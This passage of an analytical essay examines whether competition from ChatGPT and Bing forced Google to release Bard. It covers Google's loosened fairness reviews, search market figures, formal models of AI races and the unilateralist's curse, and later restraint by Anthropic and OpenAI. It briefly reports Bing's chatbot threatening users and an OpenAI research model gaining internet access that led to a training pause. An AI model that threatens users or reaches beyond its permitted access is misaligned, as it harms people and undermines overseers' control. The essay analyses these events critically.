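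If Bing's chatbot had launched without ChatGPT before it, Google would have had a strong commercial reason to respond, and it already had internal demonstrations of AI-written search answers to build on. But it might well have waited longer. Few people used Bing, so Google could have watched how they took to the chatbot before deciding. It would also have lacked the evidence Pichai took from ChatGPT that the public would accept a chatbot's mistakes. If the first chatbot most people met had gone wrong as Tay had, Google's executives could have concluded they were right to wait. No document shows what they would have done, so this is more speculative than the case without Bing, where Google's plans are on record.

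If both guesses are right, either launch alone would probably have led Google to release a chatbot eventually. Neither launch was then strictly necessary, so we can't determine which one ended Google's restraint by asking what would have happened without it. The record of December and January does show which one it was, and that was ChatGPT. Bing probably brought Bard forward, by three months at most if Google would otherwise have waited for its conference. Hinton's 2025 version, in which OpenAI moved first and Microsoft doesn't appear, fits this record better than what he said in 2023.

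## Whether competition left Google no choice, and what that shows about races

When Hinton said that Google had "no choice" about launching Bard, he presumably meant that waiting would have done it more harm than a company will accept, since no law or contract required the launch. But Google had to decide whether to release a chatbot, when to release it, and how much to check it first, and competition may have forced one of these decisions without forcing the others.

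### What Google changed to move faster

Google began loosening its checks within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. The slides that the New York Times described in January 2023 included a fast track for fairness and ethics reviews. Google also planned to let teams building AI do some of their own reviews, and to reset the level of risk it would accept. Victor, in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, reported that managers told staff to work at "Bard speed", and that a legal review of a new feature could take one day.

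Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group responsible for upholding its AI principles that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. Child safety still required 100%, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

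One employee who tested Bard before its public launch called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an employee's internal message asking Google not to launch. The next month, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled members of her team who had concluded that Bard could cause harm and was not ready. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

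Employees who complain to reporters probably aren't typical, and others at Google told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. But Gennai did not deny that her reviewers had objected. Competition wasn't the only reason Google's checks were weak. Two employees said ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary, and more than a dozen people traced the decline of ethics work at Google to the departures of Gebru and Mitchell, about two years before ChatGPT.

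It is hard to say that competition dictated how Google launched Bard. Competitive pressure led Google to relax its standard for fairness but not the one for child safety, and its leaders discussed the risks before approving the launch. Employees said the leaders had also decided that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an "experiment".

The stock market gave Google reasons both to hurry and to be careful. On 8 February 2023 Reuters found a mistake in an advertisement for Bard. The advertisement credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken them in 2004. At a presentation the same day, Google did not explain how or when Bard would become part of its search engine. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive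 after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*. Investors may have been reacting to the mistake or worrying that Google was falling behind Microsoft, and the share price doesn't show which. Google had already announced Bard, so the fall cannot explain that decision, though it may have made a long delay before the public launch harder to defend.

### What happened to Google's search business

Bing took very little business from Google. It ended 2023 with 3.4% of the global search market, less than one percentage point more than before its chatbot launched, according to the Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT fails to gain market share for Microsoft’s Bing*. Its mobile app did better, reaching 4.4 million monthly users in the United States by the end of the year. About a year after the launch, Quartz reported figures from the same research firm, StatCounter, showing that Google's share had fallen by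 about two points to 91.62%, while Bing's had risen by only a little over half a point. Google therefore lost more to other search engines than to Bing.

The US government's antitrust case against Google produced similar evidence. In September 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google in search (*United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, 2025). The court also noted that no witness at the earlier trial, which began in September 2023, had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. Google had good reason to call such a witness if it could, because it was defending itself against a monopoly charge.

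ChatGPT was much more successful than Bing. OpenAI estimated in December 2024 that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market and Gemini, the successor to Bard, had 7%, so Google's early release had not won it the new market by then. Chatbots had not replaced search engines either, and people seldom used them for the shopping queries that attract advertisers. However, an Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

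Google's executives could not know any of this in early 2023. They could see that ChatGPT was spreading fast and that Microsoft was spending billions on OpenAI. Insurance Journal mentions reports that Samsung was still considering Bing as the search engine on its devices in April. Google had also responded by the time the later figures were recorded. It may have kept its share of search partly because it added AI, and its AI-written summaries have increased American searches by 1.5 to 2%, according to evidence the court cited.

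Google knew in 2023 how well protected its search engine was. It paid browser makers, phone makers and carriers billions of dollars to make Google the default search engine, and the court found that this allowed it to keep that position "without fear of being displaced". These contracts gave Google more time than most companies would have had to answer a new rival, and it could probably have spent a few more months testing. Refusing to release any chatbot for years would have been much riskier, so Hinton was roughly right about whether to release one but not about how quickly.

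### The single-leader claim and a model of races

Hinton's more general claim was that only a single leader can hold a technology back. The argument is that the only company with a technology loses little by keeping it in the laboratory, because no rival can use it to take customers away. Once a rival can release something similar, a company that waits loses customers and no longer keeps the technology from the public. Few companies will accept that loss for so little benefit, so they release.

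*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a similar idea. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

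A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the loss it feels from the rival's success. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. The leader chooses safety level *s*. If the second team stays behind, it can expect a value of *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the chance that the leader's AI is safe and 1 − *e* is what a rival's success is worth to the second team. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and it can then expect about *s* − *d*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1,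 which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

With enmity (*e*) at 0.6, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can be completely safe. A leader that is 0.15 ahead can have a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. At that level, the second team's expected payoff is 0.1 whether it stays behind or overtakes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would expect 0.2 from staying behind and 0.35 from overtaking, so it would overtake. Halving the enmity to 0.3 would let the same leader double its safety level to 0.5.

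In this model, a smaller lead means less caution, as Hinton thought, but caution shrinks gradually instead of vanishing when a rival appears. A leader with rivals can be completely safe if its lead is at least *e*. Enmity matters as much as the lead, which is relevant to Google because OpenAI's founders had feared a DeepMind "dictatorship". A rival that feels this way will take large risks to avoid coming second, so the same lead allows the leader less safety.

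The model also shows, surprisingly, that disaster can be more likely when teams have more information. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. It rises to two thirds if both teams know both capabilities. Adding a third team raises these chances to two thirds and three quarters. ChatGPT gave Google this kind of information by showing how close a rival had come.

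The model fits the chatbot race of 2023 badly, though it is a better guide to the future race that Hinton feared. Nobody won outright in 2023, because ChatGPT, Bing and Bard all stayed on the market and coming second was still worth something. A disaster in the model is final and equally bad for every team, but Google could correct Bard's mistakes, and they hurt Google in particular, as the fall in Alphabet's value suggests. It was also unclear who was ahead, because Google had led in research while OpenAI had the first hugely popular product.

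### When the least cautious developer decides

Restraint can also fail when nobody is trying to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each judges the action separately and may be wrong. If the action is harmful, and each member has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* members acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of their examples *p* is about 16%, so with five members the chance that somebody acts is about 58%.

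Several companies had working chatbots in 2022, and only one of them had to decide to release its chatbot to the public. This is another reason a single leader might hold back for longer. Even if it were no wiser than other companies, fewer people would be in a position to make the mistake of releasing one.

The idea applies only loosely to OpenAI, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that nobody acts out of self-interest, and OpenAI reportedly hurried ChatGPT out because it feared that a competitor would be first. Their argument also counts against ChatGPT's release only if the release did more harm than good, which its many users might dispute. They propose that people in this position should be slower to act alone than their own judgement suggests. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay defending unilateral action, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history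 does not clearly support this principle.

The two theories seem to give opposite advice about openness. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people first share their data and reasoning, while Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Developers could follow both pieces of advice by sharing evidence of harm without revealing how close they are to a release, though test results often reveal both.

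### How people have used the episode

When Hinton used Google's story to argue that people should not expect a halt, more than 27,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. He had not signed it. Brown reports that Hinton expected competition between countries, such as the United States and China, to have the same effect as that between companies. In Metz's New York Times article, Hinton warned that the race between companies would become global unless global regulation stopped it. He doubted that this was possible, because a country or company can work on AI in secret more easily than on nuclear weapons.

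Yet Hinton also hoped for cooperation, telling the EmTech audience that everyone was "in the same boat" if AI threatened to take over. In the model, teams cut their precautions even though a disaster is equally bad for all of them, but the shared danger does give them a reason to accept limits that bind everyone. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and making agreements. Hinton's preference for regulation over voluntary restraint is therefore reasonable even if he exaggerated how little choice Google had.

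Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), use the Bing launch as an example of competition making companies less cautious. They contrast Nadella's talk of a race with reports weeks later that Bing's chatbot had threatened users. Google's relaxed fairness standard is arguably better evidence for their point, because Google had previously held itself to a stricter one.

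Anthropic made a similar argument about itself in February 2026, when it loosened its safety commitments and cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). Its explanation is more direct than Hinton's account of Google because the company was explaining its own decision. It is also more self-serving, since blaming competitors makes Anthropic look less responsible for the decision.

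Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the assumption that competition makes speed the sensible choice. Writing in Time in May 2023, she compared AI developers to people on thin ice who could all get what they wanted by stepping carefully. One of them considers sprinting because someone else might sprint first and less carefully. If the ice breaks, they all fall in, so moving slowly may be best even for someone who cares only about themselves. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace accepts that the companies are going fast and call it a race, but denies that this shows going fast is good for them.

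Her objection is stronger against Hinton's general rule than against his account of 2023. Nobody at Google had reason to think that Bard would break the ice for everyone, and the company could expect to gain from releasing it. When AI might cause a catastrophe, a developer that says it has no choice but to compete is assuming that a rival's victory would be worse than the added risk of disaster. It has to defend that assumption, and it can't do so by pointing to what its rivals are doing.

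### Rivals that held back without a secure lead

A company doesn't have to be the sole leader to hold back, since some with close rivals have done so. Anthropic had its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and delayed releasing it until another company had put out a similarly capable product. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discusses the delay as a costly signal, an action that shows a company's intentions because the company gives something up by taking it. It contrasts the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause. Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, was then on OpenAI's board, so she had no obvious interest in flattering a competitor.

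Anthropic was not a single leader in 2022, when Google was also holding back its chatbots. This contradicts Hinton's rule as he stated it, but it fits the weaker rule that a company can hold back until a rival releases. Even that rule needs qualifying, because Google did not follow when Character opened its chatbots to the public in 2022, and acted once a rival's chatbot had become a sensation.

Anthropic held back again in April 2026, with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, the company judged the model too good at hacking for a broad release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before other developers had anything similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting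 software flaws. Anthropic therefore probably had a lead, and the case supports Hinton more than it contradicts him.

The restriction also ended, at least in part, after two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Those safeguards may have made the release reasonable, so its timing does not prove that competition forced it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the US government restricted Fable within days, and that Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" developing the most advanced AI. The government's order is an example of the outside control Hinton thought necessary.

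OpenAI's pause is a clearer case of a company holding back without a secure lead, since Anthropic and Google had competing models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. But the pause lasted less than two weeks and did not take any product away from customers. OpenAI was also responding to something that had already gone wrong, and it could resume once it had improved its controls.

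In these cases, companies with close rivals stopped work or delayed a release, so the word "only" in Hinton's rule is wrong. Competition may still limit how long such restraint lasts and how much a company will give up for it. A stronger counterexample would be a company that kept a finished product from its customers for a year or more while a rival profited from a similar one, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did.
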